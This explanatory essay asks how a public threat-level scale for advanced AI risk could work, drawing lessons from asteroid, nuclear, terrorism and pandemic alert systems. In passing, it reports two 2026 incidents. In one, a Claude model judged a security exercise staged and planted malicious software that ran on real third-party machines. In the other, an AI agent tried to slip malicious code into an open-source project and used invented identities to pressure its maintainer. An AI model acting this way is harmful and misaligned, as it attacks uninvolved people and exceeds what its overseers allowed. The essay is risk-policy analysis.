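# Threat-level frameworks for advanced AI risk

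## What does an AI threat level report, and why have one?

A threat-level framework sorts evidence about a danger into a few published grades, so that officials and the public can see how serious and how near the danger is. Governments use such frameworks for terrorism, and astronomers use them for asteroids. Researchers and advocates have proposed several for advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the systems that companies build on them. The companies that make the models also rate them on their own scales, but no public scale is generally accepted. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, says AI has "no common measuring stick", unlike nuclear facilities, which fall into hazard categories with required safeguards for each.

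Most proposals concern the same few dangers. People could misuse a model to make a biological weapon or attack computer networks. Humans could lose control of an AI system. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, defines loss of control as a hypothetical state in which the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes. AI could also speed up its own development as models take over designing their successors, which would leave less time to deal with the other dangers.

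### The parts of a framework

Suppose a government wants to grade the danger that criminals will use AI to shut down a regional electricity network. It first has to define the danger specifically, as a blackout caused by intruders who use AI for much of the work, rather than as cybercrime in general. Then it needs indicators, which are things that, if observed, would suggest the danger is growing. One indicator might be a model completing a full practice intrusion without help. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take from intelligence work a distinction between an indicator, which is only a description, and an indication, which is a documented case of what the indicator describes, so a list of indicators can look alarming even when there are no indications.

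A rule then maps indications to levels. For example, a simple rule might raise the level from 2 to 3 after two independent confirmations of the practice intrusion. Without a rule, the level depends on the opinion of whoever chairs the meeting. An organization has to apply the rule, and it needs access to the evidence, much of which is held by companies. It also needs to know who its warnings are for, since network operators, ministers and householders cannot all use the same one.

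The last component is the set of actions each level requires, without which a level only informs people. At level 3, the operators might staff control rooms overnight and rehearse running the network by hand. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a 2026 briefing from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), recommends that government track a small set of indicators, such as how long AI systems can work on their own and how much they contribute to AI research, and tie them to decision points. The purpose is to shorten the time between a change in capability and the response to it.

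### Capability, tendency and exposure

Most AI measurements today assess capability, or what a model can do when testers ask it to. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that capabilities are sources of risk, not risks themselves. An estimate of risk needs to combine capability scores with the model's tendency to act harmfully and society's exposure to the harm.

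An incident from 2026 shows how capability, tendency and exposure differ. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave one of them a computer security exercise and told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the model worked out how to plant a malicious software package on a public site, which took capability. The model noted in its written reasoning that on the real internet this would be an actual attack, then concluded that the setting was staged and went ahead, which is evidence about tendency. The package ran on fifteen real systems whose owners had no connection with the test. How many machines would run it depended on exposure, which no test of the model could have measured.

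Security analysts have long divided risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence, and FAS applies this division to AI. Threat covers who acts, their intentions and their capabilities. Vulnerability covers where systems can fail or be manipulated, including weaknesses in the AI itself and in the institutions that adopt it. Consequence covers the scale, duration and wider effects of the harm. In a cyber attack, for example, AI adds to the threat by reducing the time and expertise an attacker needs. The vulnerabilities are complex networks and staff who fall for a convincing message. The consequences may extend well beyond the first breach, to disrupted power supplies or a military crisis.

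In misuse, a criminal supplies the intention and the model supplies some of the skill, whereas in loss of control both come from the AI system, so tendency matters much more there. Exposure corresponds to vulnerability and much of consequence. The name "threat level" is therefore a little misleading, because a grade for the whole danger has to draw on all three elements. The grade may have to rise when no new model has appeared, for example if hospitals and banks hand more of their operations to AI agents, even if the agents themselves don't change. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* considers how society could drift over the long term into a "state of vulnerability" to loss of control.

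### Severity, likelihood and imminence

Severity is how much harm the danger would cause if it came about. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates events after which people could regain control at extreme cost from events after which they never could. These events differ in severity, regardless of how likely each one is.

Likelihood is the probability that the harm occurs within a stated period. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a five percent probability of the worst loss-of-control scenario should make it a national security priority, but they don't say over what period. The period matters because a constant risk of five percent a year comes to about 64 percent over twenty years, which is far greater than a risk of five percent over a century.

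Imminence is how soon the harm, or the capability that makes it possible, could arrive. If testers expect that in three years models will be able to carry out a complete intrusion into the electricity network, the operators can replace old control equipment on their normal schedule. Three months would be too short for that, though the blackout would be no worse.

A single level combines severity, probability and timing in a way that nobody can separate. A one-in-ten chance of cutting power to 100,000 homes and a one-in-a-hundred chance of cutting it to a million both give an expected 10,000 homes without power. A scale based on expected harm gives them the same grade, but the likelier, smaller blackout calls for better everyday defences and the rarer, larger one for a plan to restart the whole network. The level can also stay the same while the factors behind it change, for instance if operators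 install backup power in the same year that better models make an attack more probable. When the level rises from 2 to 3, the public cannot tell whether the predicted damage grew, the odds worsened or the date came closer.

Britain's National Risk Register avoids part of this problem. As Touzet and colleagues describe it, the register plots each danger on a chart by impact and likelihood. Readers can compare a pandemic with a cyber attack on both measures, but the chart has no separate axis for imminence.

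### Scales that resemble a threat level

A response level grades how prepared or restricted an organisation should be, whatever the size of the danger. A famous example is DEFCON, the scale the American armed forces use to set their readiness for war. Commanders can raise readiness for an exercise when there is little danger, or keep it low when the danger is high to avoid provoking an opponent. Readiness and danger are easy to confuse. *AI Development Readiness Condition (AI-DRC)*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes DEFCON as its model and has "readiness" in its name, but its levels grade the danger, from the early stages of AI at 5 to imminent threats at 1.

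Risk tiers apply to particular AI systems. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) defines them as categories of expected harm that fix in advance which precautions a system needs. In its illustration, an 85 percent chance of minor harm and a 1 percent chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, while a 95 percent chance of minor harm and a 5 percent chance of serious harm might both be unacceptable. AI companies' own danger levels are mostly risk tiers. So is the "common hazard scale" in *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, which borrows from nuclear hazard categories and laboratory biosafety levels. Caputo and colleagues point out that society accepts risk from all the companies at once. Ten models could each be in the acceptable tier while their combined danger was unacceptable, and a threat level would have to reflect that total.

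An incident grade rates an event that has already happened. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* includes a five-level scale for the severity of the harm. A near miss scores low on such a scale but may still be strong evidence of danger. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that an AI agent had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project and had invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and the UK institute found no resulting harm. The Institute for Security and Technology still judged this the most concerning of the summer's incidents, which it collectively rated Level 2 on its own scale of 0 to 5. The paper on international responses allows for such cases by listing conditions, including loss of developer control, that trigger escalation before anyone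 has confirmed harm.

### Why publish a level at all?

The best-known argument that reading the evidence will not be enough to show people how dangerous AI is comes from *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire and let smoke into the room. Five of eight groups of three students did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone reacted 75 percent of the time, but those placed with two actors who feigned indifference reacted only 10 percent of the time. Yudkowsky's interpretation is that people hide their worry for fear of looking foolish, then take one another's calm as a sign that all is well.

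Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm gets people out of a building, even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it and nobody loses face by leaving. Artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across most intellectual work, will have no such alarm, because every sign of its approach will be open to dispute. People near a breakthrough often fail to see it coming. Two years before he helped to build the first aeroplane, Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away. Milestones also seem less significant once a machine passes them. After Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mostly concluded that chess needs less general intelligence than they had supposed. Forecasts are no more reliable. In a survey that Katja Grace and others published in 2017, specialists put an even chance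 of automating all occupations 121 years away, but only 44 years away when the question was about machines doing every task better and more cheaply. On this argument, people who wait for a clear sign will wait until it is too late to do much.

Events have since partly contradicted this. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI issued public warnings, and ABC11's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) describes a series of statements from industry leaders calling for a slowdown. In the same week the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote to the Senate with a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies. They wrote that the summer's incidents should have made it clear that the most advanced systems pose catastrophic risks. Organisations like these no longer seem embarrassed to raise the alarm. But the Institute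 for Security and Technology complained in August that analysis of the incidents had been either very alarmist or too dismissive, so the evidence was as open to dispute as Yudkowsky said it would be.

Grace (2021), in *Beyond Fire Alarms*, had already doubted that fire alarms work this way even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm rang as well, and the participants who sat among actors stayed in their seats. In another film, people ignored an alarm but moved quickly when someone in a vest told them to go. The evidence is thin (nobody wrote up the rerun), but it suggests that authority is much of what gets people to leave. Someone wrote the evacuation rule long before the alarm, when there was no risk of looking frightened.

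Grace also argues that people can become concerned without an alarm. One person mentions a smell, another agrees, and a third goes to look. Worry about the ozone layer and early genetic engineering spread this way from a few scientists, without a moment when everyone agreed. The Senate letter fits that pattern well. It is unclear whether concern can grow faster than the danger. Grace is not much more hopeful about this than Yudkowsky, and suspects that people will act together on AI too late.

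If Yudkowsky is right, a scale that waits for an unmistakable event will stay low until it is too late to act. An institution might still create common knowledge of the danger where no event can, since a minister could justify acting by citing level 3 instead of a private hunch. But people would dismiss each threshold once AI crossed it, as they did with chess, unless they had agreed beforehand what crossing it would mean. Yudkowsky also challenges anyone who proposes an alarm to show how much time would remain when it sounds and which work should start only then. A scale that requires no action at its lower levels would probably fail that test. Yudkowsky would expect little even from a good scale, because he thinks authorities who mishandle today's evidence will mishandle later evidence too.

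Grace's argument supports a scale with more modest aims. People could build a fire alarm for AI by choosing measurable benchmarks before the social pressure starts, getting authoritative agreement on what each one means and which precautions follow, and publicising how far away each one is. Such a scale would help if it gave cautious people something impersonal to point to, even if it didn't convince everyone. But one piece of Grace's advice suits a threat level badly. Grace allows that the measure behind an alarm "needn't be accurate at all", provided that it triggers a specific act of caution from specific people. That may be enough for an evacuation drill, but officials would also read a threat level as a report of the actual danger. If they found that it was arbitrary, it would lose the authority that, by Grace's own account, makes people heed an alarm.

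## How do asteroid and nuclear scales turn measurements into a level?

Asteroid threat levels are based on calculation. Astronomers measure an object's position repeatedly, work out which orbits fit the measurements, and calculate what share of those orbits hit the Earth. They also estimate the object's rough size from its brightness and its speed from its orbit, then use both to estimate the energy of an impact in megatons of TNT. The Torino scale, for the public, and the Palermo scale, for specialists, turn these results into a grade. The nuclear industry also has a public scale, but it grades accidents that have already happened.

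### The Torino and Palermo scales

The International Astronomical Union adopted the Torino scale in 1999. It gives each possible impact a whole number from 0 to 10, according to its probability and energy. In outline, NASA's *Torino Scale* describes the levels like this:

| Level | Colour | Meaning | Who should respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | Effectively no chance of a collision, or an object too small to do much damage | Nobody |
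| 1 | Green | A routine discovery; a collision is extremely unlikely | No cause for public attention |
| 2–4 | Yellow | A fairly close pass; at 3 and 4, at least a 1% chance of local or regional destruction | Astronomers; at 3 and 4 also the public and officials, if the date is under ten years away |
| 5–7 | Orange | A serious but uncertain threat, regional at 5 and global at 6 and 7 | Governments may need plans if the date is under ten years away (5) or thirty (6); countries should plan jointly at 7 |
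| 8–10 | Red | A certain collision, with local, regional or global effects | No instruction |

The number itself takes no account of the time remaining, but the advice attached to it does, and bigger dangers call for earlier planning.

The scale's wording has changed once. Levels 2 to 4 originally described objects "meriting concern", and critics complained that the scale was frightening people. According to MIT News' *Revised asteroid scale aids understanding of impact risk*, Richard Binzel, the astronomer who devised the scale, and colleagues rewrote the descriptions without changing the calculations. They also added that further tracking will most likely bring the level back to 0.

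Specialists needed something finer. Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002), in *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, pointed out that an impact in 90 days gets the same Torino level as one in 90 years. Two almost identical cases can fall on either side of a boundary, and anything below one megaton scores 0 however probable it is. They thought all this suited a public scale well, but it was little help in deciding which of many objects most needed telescope time. Their alternative, the Palermo scale, is a formula:

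P = log₁₀ [ p / (f × T) ]

Here p is the probability of the impact and T is the number of years until it would happen. The background frequency, f, is the average number of impacts on Earth each year that are at least as powerful. Chesley and colleagues set it at 0.03 × E^(−4/5), where E is the impact energy in megatons, to fit earlier estimates based largely on the Moon's craters.

A value of 0 means that the object is as likely to hit as all others of its size or larger combined, over the same period. At −2 it is a hundredth as likely, and at +1 ten times as likely. Chesley and colleagues suggested that values above 0 should be reported to the public and that those between −5 and −3 concern only professionals.

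Dividing by the background risk can rank a more probable impact below a less probable one. A NASA table from February 2025, reprinted by R&D World, includes a seven-metre object with a 10 percent chance of hitting the Earth around the end of this century. It scores −2.97, because the formula implies that objects at least that large hit more than once a year. Second in the table, at −0.92, is an asteroid 1.3 kilometres wide that has about one chance in 2,600 of hitting in the year 2880. The Torino scale has no value for this asteroid because it covers only the next hundred years.

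### Asteroid 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. Three centres calculate impact risks independently, one at NASA, one at the European Space Agency and one in Italy. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a NASA review, recounts that all three soon found a chance of roughly 0.05 percent that the asteroid would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. Their estimates were within 20 percent of one another, but the two European estimates put the asteroid at Torino 1 and NASA's put it at 0, because they fell on either side of the boundary between levels, a problem that Chesley and colleagues had described.

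More observations then raised the chance of impact. By 27 January all three centres put it above 1 percent, which took the asteroid to Torino 3. Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026) explains that the first measurements left a very long band of possible positions on the day, and the Earth covered a tiny part of it. New measurements shortened the band while the Earth was still inside it, so the Earth took up a larger share even though the asteroid had not changed course. In early January the band stretched about 9.6 million kilometres either side of the best estimate. By 18 February it stretched less than half a million, and NASA's probability peaked at 3.1 percent, while the other two centres had 2.8 and 2.3 percent.

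The Palermo value at that moment compares 2024 YR4's 3.1 percent chance of impact with the chance of a random impact at least as large over the same period. A stony asteroid 55 metres across weighs about 220,000 tonnes, and at 17 kilometres a second it would release roughly 8 megatons. The background frequency for 8 megatons is 0.03 × 8^(−4/5), or 0.0057 a year, which is about one impact every 176 years. Over the 7.8 years remaining, that gives a 4.5 percent chance of a random impact. Dividing 3.1 by 4.5 gives 0.69, whose logarithm is −0.16. NASA listed −0.18, using slightly different inputs. Even at its most alarming, 2024 YR4 was less likely to hit than some other object of its size or larger, and people live with that background risk all the time without an alert.

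The result is not precise to two decimal places, because astronomers knew only that the asteroid was between 40 and 90 metres wide. If the impact probability is held at 3.1 percent, the smaller size gives a Palermo value of about −0.5 and the larger one about +0.4. Only the larger value is above the threshold at which Chesley and colleagues wanted the public to take notice.

New observations then narrowed the band again, and it no longer included the Earth. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) gives the chance of impact as 1.5 percent on 19 February, 0.28 percent after the next night's observations and finally 0.004 percent. The Torino level was back at 0 by 23 February. The small remaining chance of hitting the Moon had grown to 4.3 percent before the James Webb Space Telescope found the asteroid again in February 2026. NASA then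 ruled out a lunar impact. AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won't Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026) reports that the new orbit also excludes any collision with the Earth in the next 100 years.

Officials acted on rules they had agreed years before. Under the rules set out in *Final Notification* (2025), the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a worldwide group of observers and modellers, must issue a warning when an object larger than about 10 metres has more than a 1 percent chance of hitting. IAWN issued its first such warning, for asteroid 2024 YR4, on 29 January 2025, and the United Nations passed it on to member states the next day. If an object is larger than 50 metres and has more than a 1 percent chance of hitting within 50 years, the space agencies are also supposed to start studying missions that might deflect it. 2024 YR4 met this second threshold by the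 estimates of the time, but the agencies treated the threshold as guidance and postponed the decision to late April or May, when the asteroid would fade from view. The possible impact was almost eight years away, so they would lose little by waiting.

The warning was strictly a false alarm, though Space Daily maintains that it was not. Better evidence removed the reason for the higher level, but nobody had made a mistake. If a system issues warnings when the chance of impact is 1 percent, about 99 in every 100 warnings should end without an impact. Astronomers can accept this because each warning requires little more than telescope time and a round of official letters.

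### The International Nuclear Event Scale

The International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear Event Scale (INES) in 1990. It runs from 0, for a deviation that doesn't matter for safety, to 7, for a major accident, and each level is about ten times as severe as the one below it. National authorities rate an event on three criteria: harm to people and the environment, damage to the barriers that hold radioactive material inside a plant, and the failure of safety systems when nothing escaped. The highest of the three ratings becomes the level. The third criterion allows authorities to rate near misses, though never above level 3.

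On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down over the following days. The Japanese regulator provisionally rated the accident at level 4 on 12 March. On 18 March it raised the rating to 5, the level of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident in the United States, and on 12 April to 7, which only the 1986 Chernobyl disaster had reached before. The last increase implied an accident about a hundred times more severe, but most of the radioactive material had already escaped in March. The rating rose because the regulator now had an estimate of the total release and had begun to treat the three reactors as one event instead of rating each separately. The government had ordered everyone within 20 kilometres to leave on 12 March, so the evacuation didn't wait for the higher rating. But anyone abroad who judged the accident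 by its level in March would have badly underestimated it.

The geophysicist David Smythe criticised the scale in the magazine *Physics Today* later that year, mainly because it mixes the size of a release with the harm done. Earthquake scientists measure these separately, as magnitude and intensity. Level 5 includes Three Mile Island because much of the reactor core melted, although little radiation got out. It also includes a 1987 accident in the Brazilian city of Goiânia, because scrap collectors broke open an abandoned radiotherapy source and four people died. Smythe also objected that the scale stops at 7. Fukushima and Chernobyl are both rated 7, although Japanese authorities estimated that Fukushima had released about a tenth as much radioactive material, which should put them a level apart on a scale with tenfold steps. Smythe proposed a logarithmic scale with no upper limit, calculated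 only from the amount released.

Neither version would have helped before the tsunami, because INES grades incidents that have already happened. On 10 March 2011, the day before, Fukushima Daiichi had no INES level, although its sea wall was already too low. A country could have no rated incidents while its plants became steadily less safe.

### Limits on accidents that have not happened

Regulators set limits on how probable future accidents may be. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, compares such limits in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines with how companies and governments manage AI risk. The US nuclear regulator requires operators to show that the chance of serious damage to a reactor core is below one in 10,000 per reactor per year, and the chance of a large radioactive release below one in a million. The US aviation regulator wants failures of critical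 systems to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours.

A limit of this kind applies to one reactor or one type of aircraft, but analysts can use it to help estimate the total risk by counting the reactors. If a hundred reactors were each exactly at the American limit, the chance of core damage in at least one of them would be about 1 percent every year. Nobody has settled what to count for AI. The risk could be measured per model, per year of use or per task, and the results would differ enormously. Engineers also estimate nuclear risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and generators that have run for decades, but AI models have no parts with a comparable record.

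Behrens and Özcan found that in all four industries, a public authority decides what counts as safe enough and the company has to prove that its product meets the standard. When they wrote, AI companies mostly supervised themselves, with loosely defined danger signs and responses. They add that other industries often got proper limits only after a disaster. The United States, for example, introduced safety rules for federal dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed.

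Britain's nuclear regulator relies less on numbers. Operators have to list every hazard and show that any further reduction in risk would cost far more than it was worth. That approach suits AI better for now, since a company can make such a case without knowing the frequency of an accident that has never happened. But the regulator has to judge each plant individually, and those judgements are hard to combine into a national level.

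### What an AI scale would have to do without

Calculating a Palermo value for the danger in the previous section, a blackout caused by criminals who use AI, requires a background rate. Analysts could get a poor one from the few known occasions when hackers have cut off electricity, most famously in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, and then estimate how far AI raises the frequency. The Moon's craters record billions of years of impacts, but analysts have no such record of people losing control of advanced AI from which to estimate a background rate.

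It also needs a physical quantity that everyone accepts. Blackouts have one, since a network operator can count the customers affected and the hours they spent without power. Megatons work for any asteroid, but no common unit covers hours without power, deaths from an engineered disease and a permanent loss of human control. Capability scores can't serve as that unit, because danger doesn't rise in proportion to them. A model that completes 80 percent of a set of hacking tasks may be far more than twice as dangerous as one that completes 40 percent if the extra tasks are the ones that attackers used to fail at. The computing power used in training is physical and fairly easy to count, but it doesn't measure what a model can do.

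The date is a bigger problem. Any 2032 impact by asteroid 2024 YR4 would have come on 22 December. AI risk has no comparable date, and the specialists in the 2017 survey moved their forecast by 77 years when the question changed. In the Palermo formula, not knowing whether a danger is two or twenty years away shifts the result by one point, as much as a tenfold error in the probability. Analysts could instead estimate the likelihood for the next twelve months only. That estimate would be usable, but it would give no warning of anything due in the second year.

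Uncertainty about an asteroid shrinks as observers keep watching, and this is the hardest feature to replace in an AI scale. While the odds for 2024 YR4 were still rising, Binzel remarked that "nature already has settled the question", as quoted in IFLScience's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Downgraded To Torino Impact Level Zero After New Observations*. Astronomers only had to find out the answer, and the asteroid didn't react to being watched. The outcome with AI still depends on what companies train next, what defenders repair, and how both respond to the warning itself. Testing can establish whether one model can complete a practice intrusion, but the next model needs its own test. A raised AI level therefore has no natural tendency to fall, so an AI version of the Torino scale, which some have proposed, would have to leave out the statement that the level will probably return to 0.

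### What carries over

Pairing an expert scale with a public one doesn't require any of these missing measurements. For AI, experts could estimate each danger separately, giving a range and stating their assumptions, and a published rule could turn those estimates into a few public levels. The two asteroid scales sometimes disagree. Chesley and colleagues listed eleven possible impacts with a Palermo value above −2, where they would expect a Torino level of at least 1, but three were at 0. The scales disagreed on these three because the impacts were relatively near in time, which only the Palermo scale takes into account. With a pair of AI scales, people could question mismatches just as easily, for example if the public level rose while every expert estimate stayed the same.

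Several institutes could also assess the same AI model independently, as the three asteroid centres do with impact risks. The centres agree on which observations to trust but use their own methods. Comparing their results shows how far a result depends on one centre's software and assumptions, according to IAWN's *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (2025), and having three centres protects against one of them going offline. That nearly happened in January 2025, when wildfires shut the NASA laboratory in California and its staff had to work from elsewhere. The AI institutes would need the same raw evidence, but AI companies keep most of their measurements private, whereas observatories send theirs to a shared public clearing house.

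A threat scale needs good instruments as much as good rules. The Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico collapsed in 2020, and a radar specialist told Borzych that it would probably have shown early on that the asteroid 2024 YR4 was not a threat. Without it, the asteroid stayed at Torino 3 for more than three weeks. An AI threat level would also stay uncertain for longer, and cause more needless worry, if nobody had funded the tests that could settle it.

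An AI scale could borrow the nuclear scale's separate criterion for failed safeguards. The agent that tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project in 2026 would then receive a rating, even though it did no known harm. Copying the ceiling of 3 on near misses would be a mistake. The ceiling makes some sense for a power station, where a broken backup system affects only one plant. But the same AI model can run in thousands of places at once, so a fault that did no harm in one of them may already be present in all the others.

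## How have alert levels for terrorism and pandemics worked?

Alert levels for terrorism and pandemics are a closer guide to the problems of an AI scale than asteroid scales are. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from physical measurements, but analysts have to judge the chance of an attack from fragments of intelligence, and of a pandemic from the first few hundred patients. As with AI, the warning can also change the outcome. Plotters who notice more police may wait or choose another target, and a government that closes schools early may keep the outbreak small and then be accused of overreacting.

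### The American colour code

The US government introduced its Homeland Security Advisory System in March 2002, six months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Green meant a low risk of attack, blue general, yellow significant, orange high and red severe. The presidential directive that created the system defined risk as the probability of an attack together with its potential gravity, so each colour combined the two.

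The national level moved between yellow and orange for nine years and never fell to blue or green. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which ran the system, used red only once, for flights from Britain in August 2006, after British police broke up a plot to blow up airliners. It then kept all flights at orange, and DHS's *Homeland Security Advisory System Review* shows they were still at that level in November 2010.

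The security specialist Bruce Schneier, in *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System*, called the colours useless because a change didn't require anyone to do anything specific. People worried, or followed official advice to buy plastic sheeting and duct tape. DHS did publish guidance for citizens and federal departments, so his criticism is slightly unfair. But the Heritage Foundation, in *The Current Threat Level*, objected that the guidance gave citizens little idea of what to do and when, and that each change risked making them more apathetic. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2004 that many agencies and states had learned of changes from the news before DHS told them.

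In 2009 a bipartisan task force reviewed the colour-coded terrorism alert system for DHS. It found indifference at best and "a disturbing lack of public confidence" at worst, in a passage reprinted in Truthdig's *Terror Alerts Stuck on Yellow*. Members split evenly over whether to keep the colours. According to Government Executive's *Task force proposes new three-level alert system* (2009), they recommended that the scale, if kept, have only three levels, with "guarded" as the normal one.

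The task force also found that DHS had no staff dedicated to managing alerts in a crisis, and asked it to establish criteria for issuing an alert or changing the level, Security Debrief reported. Without criteria, nobody could show that the conditions for yellow had ended. Officials risked very little by leaving the level at yellow, but would have been blamed if they had lowered it shortly before an attack.

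### Alerts with an expiry date

In 2011, DHS replaced its colour-coded alerts with the National Terrorism Advisory System, under which it would issue an alert only when it had information about a specific or credible threat. Each alert would call the threat either "elevated" or "imminent", as City of Miramar's *DHS Discontinues Color-Coded Alert System* explains. It would also include advice on what to do and an expiry date. The threshold for an alert was so high that DHS had issued none by December 2015, when it added bulletins, a looser kind of notice about general trends.

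DHS still issued warnings often after it gave them expiry dates. Its June 2022 bulletin, which ran until the end of November, was the sixth since January 2021, according to Security Magazine's *DHS issues national terrorism alert* (2022). But officials had to explain in writing each time why the danger was still high, which nobody had to do to keep the old alert level at yellow.

The system later had the opposite problem when DHS let a bulletin expire in November 2023 and published no other for nineteen months, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *DHS Publishes Iran-related NTAS Bulletin* (2025). The next one came on 22 June 2025, the day after American strikes on Iran. DHS's *National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin* (2025) warned that pro-Iranian hackers would probably carry out low-level attacks on American networks, and was set to expire on 22 September.

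When the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, DHS issued nothing. On the second day, HSToday's *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026) described the silence as increasingly hard to justify. Tom Warrick, a former DHS counterterrorism official quoted in Newswav's *DHS hasn't published a threat report since Trump took office*, called the silence "baffling". The public could not tell whether DHS saw little danger or had not written anything. A permanent level reduces that doubt because its publisher is always responsible for the current value.

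### Britain's five levels

Britain always has a terrorism threat level in place, set at one of five grades. Low means an attack is highly unlikely, moderate that it is possible but not likely, substantial that it is likely, severe that it is highly likely, and critical that it is highly likely in the near future. The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC), whose analysts come from the intelligence agencies, the police and government departments, sets the level independently of ministers. The Times of Israel's *UK increases terrorism threat level to severe* notes that JTAC formally reviews it every six months.

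The UK's Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC) raised the national terrorism threat level from substantial to severe on 30 April 2026, the day after an attacker stabbed two Jewish men in Golders Green, north London. In *UK National Threat Level*, the security minister, Dan Jarvis (2026), told Parliament that JTAC had made the assessment independently. The government said the stabbing was not the only reason, because the threat from individuals and small groups had been growing for some time. Police asked organisations to review their security plans. The level was still severe in late September, according to the banner on Counter Terrorism Policing's *Man jailed for sharing violent terrorist videos* (2026).

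The announcement said an attack was "highly likely", but Shropshire Fire and Rescue Service's *UK Terrorism Threat Level Raised to SEVERE* added that no intelligence suggested one was imminent. The two statements are compatible because the likelihood applies to a period, which the government gave as six months in *Threat level increase following antisemitic terror attack* (2026). British intelligence analysts generally use "highly likely" to mean a probability of 80 to 90 percent. If JTAC means the same, and the risk is spread evenly, an 85 percent chance over six months is about 27 percent in any month and 1 percent on any day. The government's notice the next day, *UK National Threat Level raised to SEVERE* (2026), gives the same definition but omits the six months, so readers of that version could not have made this calculation.

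Even with a stated period, the forecast is hard to check because the published definition doesn't specify whether a stopped plot counts as an attack. The head of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, said in October 2024 that MI5 and the police had stopped 43 late-stage plots since March 2017, or about one every two months. If those plots count, "highly likely in the next six months" was almost certainly right throughout that time. If only completed attacks count, good policing makes the forecast look wrong. The definition also omits severity, so a stabbing and a bomb in a concert hall both count as an attack.

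The British level has never been below substantial, its middle grade, since the government began publishing it in 2006. It stayed at severe for more than five years from August 2014, apart from two short periods at critical. The American colour code was similar in this respect, but British analysts do lower their level. They raised it to critical on 23 May 2017, after a suicide bomber killed 22 people at a concert in Manchester, and soldiers took over guard duties to free armed police. Four days later, after a series of arrests, JTAC returned it to severe. JTAC lowered it to substantial in February 2022, and it stayed there for four years.

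### The influenza phases of 2009

The World Health Organization (WHO) used six phases for influenza pandemics. Under its 2009 guidance, the first three covered viruses that circulated mostly in animals. Phase 4 meant that a virus was spreading from person to person well enough to cause outbreaks in a community. Phase 5 meant that it was causing these outbreaks in two countries in one WHO region, and phase 6 meant that it had also caused them in another region. None of the phases depended on how ill people became.

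A new H1N1 influenza virus, known as swine flu, appeared in Mexico early in 2009. WHO raised its pandemic alert from phase 3 to phase 4 on 27 April, to phase 5 two days later and to phase 6 on 11 June. Most patients were recovering without treatment, and WHO described the pandemic's severity as moderate when it declared phase 6. Shortly before, WHO official Keiji Fukuda had acknowledged that people would expect a higher phase to mean more concern, but explained that it meant only wider spread.

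Phase 6 activated advance vaccine contracts in some countries, and critics accused WHO of rushing the declaration to enrich manufacturers. An independent committee investigated and found no evidence of commercial influence, as reported in WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011). If anything, WHO had waited too long, because several governments had pleaded with it in May to wait for stronger evidence of sustained spread before declaring phase 6.

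The suspicion was partly WHO's own fault. Until 4 May 2009, one of its web pages described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". Staff then removed the phrase without explanation, so WHO appeared to have loosened its definition during an outbreak. Several countries also ended up with unused vaccine, because public interest had faded by the time supplies were plentiful and one dose was usually enough, although planners had expected to need two.

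The committee was less critical of the early alarm. In one study of 899 hospital patients in Mexico, 58 became critically ill and 41 percent of those died. In August 2009, advisers to the American government published a scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 deaths in the United States. The midpoint was about five times the later estimate of actual deaths. Officials had also spent years preparing for H5N1 bird flu, which killed about 60 percent of people with confirmed infections but rarely spread from person to person. Many of their plans did not suit the 2009 virus, which spread easily and killed a far smaller share of the people it infected.

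WHO had considered grading severity before the pandemic. The United States already had a five-point index based largely on the share of patients who die, but WHO decided in 2008 that no predetermined index could work for every country. Severity also proved difficult to measure during the pandemic. Mexico at first admitted every patient to hospital to slow the spread, which raised its hospitalisation rate regardless of how severe the illness was. AI incident reports would have the same weakness, since a company that looks harder for misbehaviour will usually report more of it.

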